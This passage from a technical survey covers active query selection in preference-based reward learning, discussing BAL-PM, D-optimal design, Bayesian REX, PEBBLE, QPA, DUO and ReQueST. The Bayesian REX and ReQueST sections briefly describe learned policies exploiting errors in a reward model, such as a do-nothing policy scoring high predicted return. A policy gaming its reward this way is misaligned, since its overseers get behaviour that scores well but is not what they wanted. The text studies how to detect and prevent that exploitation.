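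Over 75 rounds, the learner collected about 24,000 answers, all from people who had labelled the dataset for an earlier project. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random querying to predict preferences equally well on new Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the pool did not contain. The saving on Reddit was nearly the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Choosing queries by mutual information alone was no better than random querying on Reddit, in line with Gleave and Irving's result, but it was better on the news articles.

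With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a reward model trained on the full dataset, which is about four times as large. This fourfold difference doesn't measure the benefit of choosing queries, because random querying would have needed only about 36,000 labels to reach the same level if the 33% saving held at that point.

Melo and colleagues also used a separate set of labelled comparisons, not counted in the savings, to decide when to stop training and to tune the method's settings. For the Reddit data, this set held 33,083 comparisons, more than the learner itself collected. A project that pays for its labels would need a much smaller set, and the settings might then be less well tuned. However, performance didn't depend closely on β, and a value ten times too large or too small still worked well.

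Melo and colleagues measured success by average log-likelihood, the negative of the cross-entropy loss. Unlike accuracy, it is higher when a model is confident where it is right and unsure where people disagree. They did not use the reward models to train a language model, and showed only that better log-likelihood led to better choices in a toy problem whose prompts and responses were single numbers. The 33% saving therefore applies to learning to predict preferences, and the effect on a trained policy could be smaller or larger.

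### What the entropy term contributed

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM with parts of its score removed or replaced. Without the entropy term, the method scores comparisons by mutual information alone and chooses redundant ones. If mutual information is removed instead, the method covers the prompts well but doesn't account for which comparisons the reward model still gets wrong. Both versions did worse than the full method, as did a version that favoured prompts similar to those already chosen. This last result suggests that the gain came from spreading the prompts out, not just from adding a second term.

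They also replaced the mutual information with the entropy of the mean prediction, keeping the diversity term. This did much worse, which fits entropy's tendency to select near-ties. The diversity term doesn't correct this, because a batch can consist of near-ties about 320 different posts.

Adding randomness can also vary a batch, and it takes less computation. For example, a rule can draw comparisons with probabilities that rise with their mutual information. BAL-PM beat three such rules on both datasets. Its entropy term also improved two other uncertainty scores, one based on dropout, so it may be useful with whatever uncertainty estimate a project already has.

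Not all later methods include such a term. Feng and colleagues' *DUO* filters robot queries by clustering, and Holk's thesis keeps the clusters of VARIQuery, but *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) chooses prompts for a language model by ensemble disagreement alone. Each ensemble member votes for the best of 20 responses, and the prompts with the most divided votes go to the labeller. Each selected prompt supplies only one pair of responses, which prevents the kind of repetition that Melo and colleagues found. But AERO could still fill a batch with different prompts that all test the same weakness.

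### When diversity is enough, and when distance misleads

Choosing comparisons for diversity alone is most likely to work as well as choosing them by uncertainty at the start, when uncertainty estimates are weakest. BAL-PM fits this pattern, since its entropy term influenced the early batches most and mattered less as the chosen prompts covered the space. Once the space is covered, distance can't show which kinds of behaviour need a second or third answer.

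The benefit of a diversity term also depends on how repetitive the queries would be without it. If comparisons were spread evenly over the 14,000 Reddit posts, only about 1% of a random batch of 320 would repeat a post. Random batches are therefore already diverse, so within a batch, a diversity term does more to reduce the repetition caused by choosing by uncertainty than to improve on random choice. It can still help across batches, because random querying keeps selecting posts from earlier batches.

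Distance between prompts is only a rough guide to whether two comparisons are redundant. Two pairs of summaries of the same post may differ in separate ways, one in accuracy and the other in length, so both answers could be useful. Conversely, summaries of two unrelated posts may test the same preference for short sentences. BAL-PM measures the spread of the prompts and relies on the ensemble to account for differences between responses. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered across the feature space.

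Swapping the two segments of a query reverses the sign of its difference vector, so (7, 1) becomes (−7, −1). The question is the same, but the two vectors are more than 14 apart, so a method that uses ordinary distance would treat them as very different queries. The learner can avoid this by measuring the distance to both versions of a query and using the smaller distance.

Spreading queries apart also doesn't make each one easier to answer. *S-EPOA* (2024) points out that ensemble disagreement tends to favour pairs with similar true rewards. Suppose the ensemble members' estimates of the reward gap between two segments typically vary by 0.4. Near a gap of zero, the Bradley-Terry curve is steep, so the predicted probabilities vary by about 0.1. Near a gap of 3, the curve is flatter and they vary by only about 0.02. A shortlist based on this disagreement may therefore consist largely of pairs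 that are hard to compare, and clustering would only spread them across more kinds of behaviour.

The learner can also avoid such pairs by looking at the distance between the two segments in a query. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of segments that are easy to compare. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues), one of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, learns a feature space in which segments lie far apart if people can clearly tell which is better. Distance then reflects preferences and not just appearance, but the learner needs some preference labels to train this space, so it has to choose its first queries another way.

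## How can uncertainty be computed inside a learned representation?

Most methods in the last section used features to avoid repetition, and an ensemble or other sampled reward models to estimate uncertainty. A simpler design uses the features for both. The learner freezes the features, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. A single matrix records how precisely the answers so far determine each combination of weights, so the learner doesn't need an ensemble or dropout.

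### A distribution over the weights

Write f(A) for the features of segment A, added up over its steps, and w for the weights, one for each feature. The segment's total reward is w · f(A). For a query that compares A with B, the reward gap is

R(A) − R(B) = w · z, where z = f(A) − f(B)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting w to the answers is logistic regression with the query's difference vector z as input. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this connection for language models, whose features can come from the network's final hidden layer. Comparisons reveal only the weights that affect reward differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, has the same value for both responses, so its entry in z is zero. Its weight stays unknown, but that weight can't affect which response is better.

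The uncertainty is easiest to derive if we first pretend that each answer y is a noisy measurement of the gap itself, with bell-shaped noise of variance 1. Suppose also that each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any answers arrive. The probability of a weight vector, given the answers, is then proportional to

exp(−½ ‖w‖²) × exp(−½ (y1 − w · z1)²) × exp(−½ (y2 − w · z2)²) × ...

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is a bell curve too. Collecting the squared terms gives the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the information matrix:

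V = I + Σ z zᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, z zᵀ is the table of products between the entries of z, and the sum runs over the answered queries. For a new query, the variance of the predicted gap is

score = z · V⁻¹z

This is the squared length of z, except that V⁻¹ shrinks the components of z along directions that earlier queries have covered. The answers y1 and y2 do not appear in V, so in this simplified model the uncertainty depends only on which questions the learner has asked.

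### D-optimal design

Suppose the candidate pool holds three queries, with difference vectors (2, 0), (1.9, 0.1) and (0, 1.5). Before any answers, V is the identity matrix, so the scores are the vectors' squared lengths, which are 4, 3.62 and 2.25. The learner asks the first query, which raises the top-left entry of V from 1 to 5. The second query's score falls to 1.9²/5 + 0.1², or about 0.73, while the third query's score stays at 2.25. The learner therefore asks the third query next and skips the second, which is nearly a copy of the first, without needing a separate diversity term.

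This rule is a step-by-step version of D-optimal design, a classical method for planning experiments. D-optimal design picks the measurements that maximise the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. Each new query multiplies the determinant by 1 plus its score:

det(V + z zᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + z · V⁻¹z)

In the example, the determinant rises from 1 to 5 and then to 16.25. If the learner had asked the two queries with the highest initial scores, the determinant would have reached only 8.66.

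In the same model, the mutual information between an answer and the weights is ½ log2(1 + score), so variance, mutual information and D-optimal design all rank the queries in the same order. The learner can also choose a whole batch of queries before it sees any answers, by updating V after each pick.

However, the scores depend on the scale of the features. If the second feature were twice as large, the third query would become (0, 3) and score 9, so the learner would ask it first. These scales come from the encoder's training task, such as reconstructing images, so the first few choices partly reflect that task. The effect fades as answers accumulate, because rescaling a feature changes V along with z.

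D-optimal design also doesn't account for how the weights will be used. Suppose the agent has to choose between two policies whose expected features differ by (0, 1). The difference in their expected returns initially has a variance of 1. The first query leaves it at 1, while the third cuts it to 1/3.25, or about 0.31. D-optimal design still starts with the first query. With linear features, the learner can compute these variances from the same matrix, so choosing queries for their effect on the policy, as Lindner and colleagues proposed, takes much less computation.

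### How Bradley-Terry answers change the update

A labeller reports a choice, not a measurement of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information matrix becomes

H = I + Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where p is the current predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first segment. The factor p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so an answer carries as much information as a measurement of the gap with a noise variance of at least 4.

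In the example, refitting the model after the first answer gives p = 0.74 and a factor of 0.19. The near-copy's score then falls only to 2.05, slightly below the third query's 2.25. If other answers had already made the first answer predictable, with p = 0.95, the factor would be 0.0475. The near-copy would still score 3.04, and the learner would ask it next.

This happens because the score measures uncertainty about the size of the gap, even when the gap's sign is almost certain. A D-optimal rule for Bradley-Terry answers also multiplies each candidate's score by its own p(1 − p). If the near-copy also had p = 0.95, its score would drop to 0.14, while the third query would score 0.56 at p = 0.5.

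Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest length under H⁻¹, without this extra factor. Their practical version uses the simpler matrix V, which takes less computation to update, and fills each batch with the highest-scoring queries before updating it. With a batch of two, it would pick the first query and its near-copy. Updating V after the first pick could prevent this repetition.

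### Bayesian REX

With Bradley-Terry answers, the posterior is no longer an exact bell curve. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, drew samples from it directly. Their method, Bayesian REX (short for Reward Extrapolation), learned to play Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations, which give 66 pairwise preferences:

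1. Train an encoder to turn each game state into 64 features. Four of its training tasks need no preferences: predicting the action between two successive states, predicting the next state, estimating how many steps separate two states, and reconstructing the image. A fifth task uses the rankings.
2. Freeze the encoder and add up the features over each demonstration.
3. Propose a random change to the weights, and accept or reject it according to how well the new weights explain the 66 preferences. Repeat this many times, so that the accepted weights form a sample from the posterior.
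4. Train a policy on the average reward function or the most probable one.

Step 3 is fast because each proposal needs only 12 sums of 64 products. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. An older Bayesian method, which has to train a policy for every proposed reward function, took more than ten hours for one sample.

Policies trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, the policy scored 391 points on average, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. Combining the unlabelled tasks with the rankings also worked better than using either alone.

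The posterior helped expose a policy that exploited errors in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of zero but an average predicted return of 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of the best of four partly trained policies. However, the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best trained policy, so the predicted return for doing nothing varied widely across the reward functions in the posterior.

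The Breakout results were harder to interpret. A policy with a true score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, while a policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1. Uncertainty was high for unfamiliar behaviour, which in this case was also good. Brown and colleagues then took one run from each policy and ranked it above or below all 12 demonstrations. The good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the other policy's fell to −13.5.

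Those two runs illustrate well what a chosen query can do, but the researchers picked them by hand and did not compare them with randomly chosen runs. Ranking each run against 12 demonstrations also amounts to 24 comparisons. Bayesian REX mainly shows that a posterior on pretrained features is practical for games with image inputs. It did not test whether active querying saves labels.

### Chosen queries with answers in words

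Hirota, Yang and colleagues at the University of Southern California (2025) used learned features with a richer kind of answer in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. The robot shows the person a single movement, and the person says how to improve it, for example that the robot should move farther from the stove.

One network turns movements into vectors, and a pretrained language model turns sentences into vectors in the same space. The training data are pairs of movements with a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first. If s is the sentence's vector, the main part of the training objective is

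loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−s · (f(B) − f(A))))]

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the sentence's embedding in place of the reward weights. It makes the embedding of "move faster" point from slower movements toward faster ones. In two simulated environments, the sentence embedding pointed the right way for 85% and 83% of test examples.

When a person comments on movement A, the learner treats the comment as a preference for an imaginary movement, whose vector is f(A) + s, over A. It also infers that the person cares more about the change they mentioned than about others they could have mentioned. One comment therefore provides several comparisons for training the reward model.

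To choose the next movement, the learner assumes a linear reward and draws weight vectors from a bell-shaped approximation to the posterior. It then picks the movement whose reply has the highest mutual information with the weights. The learner uses the linear model only to choose queries, and trains a neural network on the replies as the final reward model.

The researchers tested the type of feedback and the choice of queries in separate studies, each with ten people and 20 questions per method. Participants answered a survey about each method and rated the movement that the learned reward ranked highest.

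| Change | Held fixed | Average survey score | Ratings of the robot's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences instead of comparisons | Random queries | 23.9% higher | Significantly better |
| Chosen instead of random queries | Sentences | 8.31% higher | No significant difference |

Most of the measured benefit thus came from the type of feedback. People also took 11.3% less time per answer when typing sentences than when comparing two movements, partly because they had to watch only one. But the system first needed a set of movements paired with descriptions, which comparisons do not require.

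The test of active querying was unlikely to show much benefit, because the pool held only 32 movements. If neither method repeated a movement, any two sets of 20 would share at least eight. In simulations with larger pools, learning was faster with actively chosen queries than with random ones. Choosing queries with ensembles also worked well, so the linear posterior was not essential. The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of a few features, which suited the linear assumption.

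Hirota and colleagues did not test actively chosen comparisons. Their results therefore leave open whether selection would have helped more with ordinary comparisons.

### A proof that random prompts can miss a rare case

With linear features, researchers can also prove how many answers a learner needs. Das and colleagues constructed a problem on which random querying fails. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 prompts with two responses each. The difference vector is (1, 0) for 9,999 of them and (−0.5, 0.87) for the remaining one. The true weights are about (9.2, 16.0), so the first response is better by about 9.2 on every prompt.

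A learner that asks about 100 random prompts has at least a 98% chance of missing the odd one and being told every time that the first response is better. In that case, the best-fitting weights of the allowed size are (18.4, 0). They give the odd prompt's first response a score 9.2 lower than its second, so the policy picks the wrong response.

Choosing by length would find the odd prompt by the second question. All prompts start with a score of 1, but after one question about an ordinary prompt, the other ordinary prompts score 0.5 and the odd one scores 0.875.

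The proof concerns the largest loss on any prompt. Random querying would still get 9,999 of the 10,000 prompts right, so the failure would barely change the average loss. Whether the failure matters depends on what the rare prompt is about.

For their active method, Das and colleagues proved an upper limit on the same worst-case loss. With d features and T answers, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights, it is

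d × √(κ / T)

where κ is the inverse of the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. The limit falls as the learner collects answers, but κ can be enormous. In the example with the odd prompt, p is 0.9999 and κ is at least 10,000, so with 100 answers the limit is at least 20. The policy can lose only 9.2 on any prompt, so this guarantee tells us nothing there. The two theorems don't establish that active querying beats random querying on the same problem, although the calculation of the scores shows that it would in this case.

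### A limit on the number of questions

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) studied a learner that receives prompts one at a time and asks about a prompt only when the length of the difference vector, measured with V⁻¹, exceeds a threshold Γ.

The determinant of V shows why such a learner eventually stops asking. Each question above the threshold multiplies the determinant by more than 1 + Γ². But if no difference vector is longer than 1, the determinant after n questions can be at most (1 + n/d)^d. The number of questions must therefore satisfy

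n × ln(1 + Γ²) ≤ d × ln(1 + n/d)

With two features and a threshold of 0.5, the learner can ask at most 22 questions, even if it receives a million prompts.

The threshold also has to be low enough for the learner to choose good responses without asking. Let Δ be the smallest reward gap, over all prompts, between the best response and any worse one. Ji and colleagues proved that a threshold proportional to Δ/√d is low enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of questions then grows at most as

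d² / Δ²

The total reward lost to poor choices also stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

These limits can be very loose. Doubling the number of features d, or halving the smallest gap Δ, quadruples the number of questions they allow. A language model with 7 billion parameters may have 4,096 features, for which d² is nearly 17 million. Among thousands of prompts, some will have two responses of almost equal quality, which makes Δ tiny. The learner also needs the value of Δ in advance. The suggested alternative is to try several values, which could use more labels.

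The version that Ji and colleagues built for language models instead asks a person when the model's predicted reward gap is small, regardless of how well earlier answers cover the features. They acknowledge that their proof does not apply to this rule.

### Asking until the ranking is clear

A learner that only needs to rank pairs correctly can stop asking about a pair once it is clear which option is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise both D-optimal design and G-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance among the candidates, for ignoring this.

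Suppose the learner estimates one gap as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first gap is more uncertain but certainly positive, while the second could have either sign. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm scores each query by

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

The scores are −1 and 0.4, so the learner asks about the second pair.

The new rule can need far fewer answers when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. In their example, each of d queries tests a different feature, and the true gaps are all 1 except for one small gap, ε. Choosing the query with the greatest length spreads the answers almost evenly, so every query gets about as many answers as the hardest one needs. The total grows as d/ε², compared with d + 1/ε² for the new rule. With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

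About half of the 200 answers go to the closest pair, for which the labeller prefers the better option only 52.5% of the time. Ranking that pair correctly improves the reward by just 0.1. The rule therefore suits someone who needs every pair ranked correctly, but it uses labels poorly if the aim is a good policy and small mistakes are acceptable.

Zhao and Jun's second algorithm comes with a guarantee that adapts to the problem at hand. The main term in its label requirement is proportional to

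ρ = min over query plans of [max over pairs of (variance of the gap / gap²)]

where a query plan is the share of questions that each pair receives, and the variance comes from the Bradley-Terry information matrix. A problem is easy by this measure if a good plan can make every gap's uncertainty small relative to the gap itself. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower limit for any method that reliably ranks every pair. If no true gap exceeds 2, the main term is within a factor of about 1.2 of that limit, apart from constants and logarithms. If gaps can reach 5, the factor is about 19.

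The complete algorithm is far from practical. With 64 features, as in Bayesian REX, the formula for the length of its initial warm-up phase gives more than 5 million answers. After the main phase, the algorithm repeats all the queries from that phase, because the proof requires that the choice of queries not depend on the answers used for the final fit. This doubles the labels for that phase and assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, whereas a person with a settled opinion would give the same answer again.

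### What fails when the features change

All three guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. Das and colleagues extend their analysis to some other reward models, and *ActiveDPO*, a method for language models, drops the linear assumption, which its summary calls restrictive. If the assumption is wrong, more answers still narrow the posterior but don't make it correct.

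Developers often train the whole reward model on the preferences, which changes the features as well as the weights. The old matrix V no longer matches the new vectors. Suppose the learner has asked the query (2, 0), so that V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal, and retraining then swaps the two features. The answered query becomes (0, 2), and its score rises from 0.8 to 4. The unanswered query (0, 1.5) becomes (1.5, 0), and its score falls from 2.25 to 0.45. The learner would therefore repeat the answered query instead of asking the unanswered one.

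The learner can recompute the matrix V by running the labelled segments through the new encoder. But features trained on the answers may lose distinctions that no answer has tested yet. If the first 50 comparisons all concern speed, the encoder could learn to give level and tilted cups the same vector, and the learner would never select a comparison that tests tilt. Brown and colleagues added unlabelled training tasks because they expected features trained on a few preferences to miss things that matter. Zhao and Jun avoided the problem in their language-model experiments by freezing the network and training only the final weights.

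Freezing the encoder is harder to justify when the agent's behaviour keeps changing. An encoder trained on clips of a robot crawling may map two very different ways of running to almost the same vector, so a comparison between them gets a low score. A reasonable compromise is to retrain the encoder periodically on the agent's unlabelled behaviour, as REED does, and then rebuild V from the stored clips. Preferences then affect the features only indirectly, by influencing which behaviour the agent produces. None of the three proofs covers this case.

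## Where do the candidate queries come from?

An acquisition function can only rank the queries in its candidate pool. If a robot has never stood up, the function cannot select a comparison between two ways of standing. Even if the robot has stood up, the pool may not include those recordings, because the learner scores only a small sample of the possible pairs.

### How many candidates are enough

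Scoring all 499,500 pairs from a thousand clips would be feasible, because the reward model has to process each clip only once and each pair then needs only a subtraction. But an agent that has trained for a million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, has stored about 951,000 different 50-step clips. These make roughly 450 billion pairs, so the learner has to sample from them.

Suppose 1% of the pairs are informative. The chance that a sample of n pairs contains at least one of them is

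1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of pairs are informative, a random pool of 50 pairs has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. In the other 60% of rounds, the learner would have no informative pair to choose, whichever score it used. With 300 pairs, the chance rises to 95%. Informative clips can be this rare or rarer, for instance in a grid world where the agent seldom goes near the lava.

A larger sample helps less when both clips have to be unusual. If 1% of clips show a backflip, about 2% of random pairs include one, but only 1 pair in 10,000 compares two backflips. The labeller needs that kind of pair to show how a backflip should look. A sample of 500 pairs has only a 5% chance of containing one, and no sample of any size will contain one if the agent has never tried a backflip.

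### PEBBLE

At the start of training, an agent acts more or less at random. A robot that does this mostly twitches, and a labeller can learn little from two clips of twitching. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore had the agent explore before anyone labelled anything. During this stage, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states it visits:

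H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

Here p(s) is the density of visits around state s. The entropy is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly. The learner doesn't know p(s), but it can estimate it from distances, because states in a crowded region have close neighbours. Suppose the agent has stored N states, each a list of q numbers, and the k-th nearest neighbour of s is at distance R. A ball of radius R around s then holds about k of the N states, and its volume is proportional to R^q. The density is therefore proportional to k / (N × R^q), and −log p(s) is q × log R plus terms that don't depend on R. Without the constants, this gives the exploration reward:

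r(s) = log ‖s − s(k)‖

where s(k) is the k-th nearest neighbour among all the states stored so far. If that neighbour is 0.01 away, the reward is −4.6, and if it is 1 away, the reward is 0. Each visit adds another stored state to the region, so the reward there falls and the agent does better by moving on.

PEBBLE starts collecting preferences after 10,000 steps of exploration. For the walking and running robots, it collects more about every 20,000 steps. It retrains an ensemble of three reward models on these preferences and recalculates the reward of every stored step. PEBBLE trains its policy with an off-policy algorithm, which also learns from the behaviour of earlier policies. Without the recalculation, it would learn from rewards that outdated reward models had assigned to the old steps.

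With 1,400 answers from a simulated labeller, PEBBLE did as well on two-legged walking, four-legged walking and cheetah running as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PrefPPO, the updated version of the 2017 method, did not match its counterpart trained on the true reward with up to 2,100 answers. The researchers also acted as labellers, teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200.

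Lee and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ten times with each version of the method to measure what each part contributed. Recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final score further. Exploration also helped PrefPPO on the two-legged and four-legged robots. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the labeller seeing more varied clips. However, exploration also lets the policy practise moving and provides more data to train it on, and the experiment does not separate these benefits from the effect on the queries.

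Lee and colleagues also compared choosing queries at random, by ensemble disagreement, and by entropy after exploration. Disagreement and entropy both did better than random querying on four-legged walking, but neither helped on the two-legged robot or the cheetah. On the robot-arm tasks, they made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window but generally helped on harder tasks. One possible reason they helped the four-legged robot is the range of behaviour in its pool. Its state has 58 numbers, compared with 24 for the two-legged robot and 17 for the cheetah, so a random draw may be more likely to miss the useful comparisons.

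### Exploration and representation

Exploration without rewards and representation learning without labels are easy to confuse because both can happen before the first query. Exploration changes what the agent does, while representation learning changes how the learner describes that behaviour. PEBBLE's exploration stage learns no features because it measures distances between raw states. An autoencoder like VARIQuery's produces features but adds no new behaviour to the agent's records.

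Poor exploration limits what a representation can capture. An encoder trained only on crawling has no examples from which to learn features that distinguish two ways of running. In Yang and colleagues' maze task, the exploring agent had rarely visited the room that contained the goal, so a better encoder could have helped only a little.

A poor measure of distance can also misdirect exploration. When distance is measured between raw states, an odd elbow angle counts as new behaviour even if no labeller would care about it, and with camera images, a change in lighting could as well. Measuring distance between learned features could reduce this problem if the features reflect what people care about.

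Many experiments on representations already include exploration. For example, REED's savings came from adding its features to PEBBLE, so they are in addition to whatever PEBBLE's exploration stage contributed.

A single exploration stage at the start may not be enough, because the policy later settles into a narrow range of behaviour. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies, one to maximise the learned reward and the others to provide variety, and draws candidate queries from the recent behaviour of all of them. *SENIOR*, by Ni and colleagues, instead uses the preferences collected so far to direct exploration towards states that interest people.

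### Queries about behaviour the policy no longer shows

A varied pool can also contain too much irrelevant behaviour. Once a robot has learned to run, the ensemble may still disagree strongly about which of two old clips of it crawling is better. A human's answer would make the reward model more accurate overall but do little to improve how the robot runs.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is why carefully chosen queries often do barely better than random ones. In its demonstration, a point has to cross a square to reach a goal, using only eight queries. Both random querying and ensemble disagreement typically selected clips from places the current policy was unlikely to visit. Selecting only recent clips performed much better.

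They also give a mathematical reason to focus on current behaviour. An off-policy algorithm of this kind improves the policy by estimating the value of each action, which is the discounted total reward that should follow it. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and α the average error that training adds to the value estimates there. The average error in the estimated values is then at most

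ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount. If γ is 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can produce a value error of 1. Errors about crawling don't appear in the formula if the robot no longer crawls.

The proof treats the distribution of visited states as unchanged from one step to the next. More importantly, the bound covers only what the policy already does, but improving the policy also requires good estimates for actions it rarely takes.

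The remedy is to draw queries only from the latest trajectories (complete recorded episodes). Hu and colleagues usually used the last 10, while their version of PEBBLE used the last 100. They picked clips from these trajectories at random, so they needed only one reward model and no uncertainty estimate. Their full method, QPA, also draws half of the data for each policy update from recent behaviour and uses each labelled pair to produce 20 additional pairs of shorter clips for training the reward model.

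The table compares QPA with PEBBLE using ensemble disagreement. Scores are averages over five runs with a simulated labeller.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE, disagreement | QPA, random recent clips | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
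| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

With 60 answers, QPA did better than PEBBLE did with 150 on the two-legged robot and 140 on the cheetah, so it needed less than half as many answers on both. The difference on the four-legged robot is less certain, because the standard deviation across runs was about 300 points for both methods. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA's success rate was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher.

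These results combine three changes, so they don't show how much the queries contributed. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues changed only the source of PEBBLE's queries, on two-legged walking and running and on the cheetah. The current policy was then much more likely to take the actions in the selected clips, and the scores rose considerably. Random querying from a pool of recent, relevant clips therefore did better than ensemble disagreement over a broader pool. The experiment doesn't show whether disagreement would have improved the choice within the recent clips.

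The pool can also become too narrow. Hu and colleagues note that clips from very few trajectories tend to look alike, which makes comparisons less informative. But in four-legged running, widening the pool to the last 50 trajectories removed the advantage of asking about recent clips. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored behaviour also reduced performance. A learner that asks only about recent clips relies on its policy to find new behaviour. QPA's policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and removing this bonus made a marked difference to performance.

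### DUO

DUO, by Feng and colleagues, combines on-policy candidates with an uncertainty score and a diversity filter. Each round of queries works as follows:

1. Measure how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored trajectory, and sample trajectories that score above average.
2. Cut the sampled trajectories into clips and pair the clips at random.
3. Discard every pair for which all the reward models predict the same winner.
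4. Score each remaining pair by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps.
5. Group these pairs into clusters, and ask the labeller about the pair closest to the centre of each cluster.

The measure in step 1 is

O = Σ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability, or for continuous actions the density, that the current policy gives to action a in state s, and the sum runs over the trajectory. The chance of sampling a trajectory is proportional to how far its O lies above the mean. If four trajectories have values of −10, −20, −30 and −40, the mean is −25. The learner picks the trajectory at −10 with a probability of 75% and the one at −20 with 25%, and it never picks the other two. Unlike a cut-off by age, this rule can keep an old trajectory that still resembles what the policy does now.

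The pairs from the earlier table of scores illustrate steps 3 and 4. Pair B, with two predictions of 0.05 and two of 0.95, has a gap of 0.9 and ranks high. Pair A, where every prediction is 0.5, has a gap of zero. DUO discards pair C, with predictions from 0.6 to 0.9, because all the ensemble members favour the first clip. Feng and colleagues chose the gap because variance and mutual information may need many members to estimate accurately, and DUO normally has three. In a large ensemble, a single unusual member could determine the gap.

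For step 5, DUO describes each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every step, so a pair of 50-step clips becomes a list of 50 numbers. Feng and colleagues did not cluster by the states themselves, because many clips that look different are equally bad, and a batch could fill up with varied failures. But because this description comes from the reward model, it can miss differences between clips. If the reward model ignores the tilt of a cup, two clips that differ only in tilt have a predicted difference of zero at every step. Step 3 or 4 will probably have removed that pair already, since the ensemble members agree on it. An unsupervised representation could still tell the clips apart.

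An automatic rule sets the number of clusters, so the number of queries varies from round to round. DUO therefore often uses fewer queries per round than planned, and its budget lasts longer into training.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods built on PEBBLE. They used seven tasks, with five runs each and a simulated labeller. DUO had the best final performance on two-legged walking with 200 answers and on four-legged walking with 1,000, where it did almost as well as training on the true reward. On the cheetah task, it did slightly worse than QPA. It did best on three of the four robot-arm tasks. On the fourth, opening a door, all the methods reached a similar success rate, but DUO needed only about 2,760 answers, while the others used almost all the answers they were allowed.

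Part of this advantage came from the timing of DUO's queries. DUO kept collecting answers after the other methods had finished, so its later queries concerned a more skilled policy. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similarly long schedule on four-legged walking, all of them improved, although DUO stayed ahead. Spreading out queries can therefore help even if the way of choosing them stays the same.

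Removing the on-policy sampling, the uncertainty score or the diversity filter worsened DUO's performance, so each part seems to help. On four-legged walking, DUO did better than the other methods with four of the five kinds of irrational simulated labeller. QPA did slightly better with the fifth kind, which sometimes gave the wrong answer.

DUO's test with a human labeller is anecdotal. One person, who already knew the task, answered 150 queries from DUO and 150 from PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand.

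### Constructing a query instead of waiting for one

A learner can also construct behaviour that the agent has never produced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this with a method called ReQueST. They trained a model of the environment on unlabelled behaviour, then searched for the imaginary trajectory τ that maximised

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

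J is the acquisition function, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned model, and λ sets the importance of realism. When states are images, the search takes place in the feature space of a variational autoencoder, whose decoder turns the result back into images for the labeller.

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions in turn: high ensemble disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and distance from behaviour that already has labels. Trajectories with high predicted reward show the labeller what the reward model currently treats as ideal. If one shows a car driving off the road, the labeller can correct the reward model before a policy learns to exploit the mistake. The labeller marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could also work.

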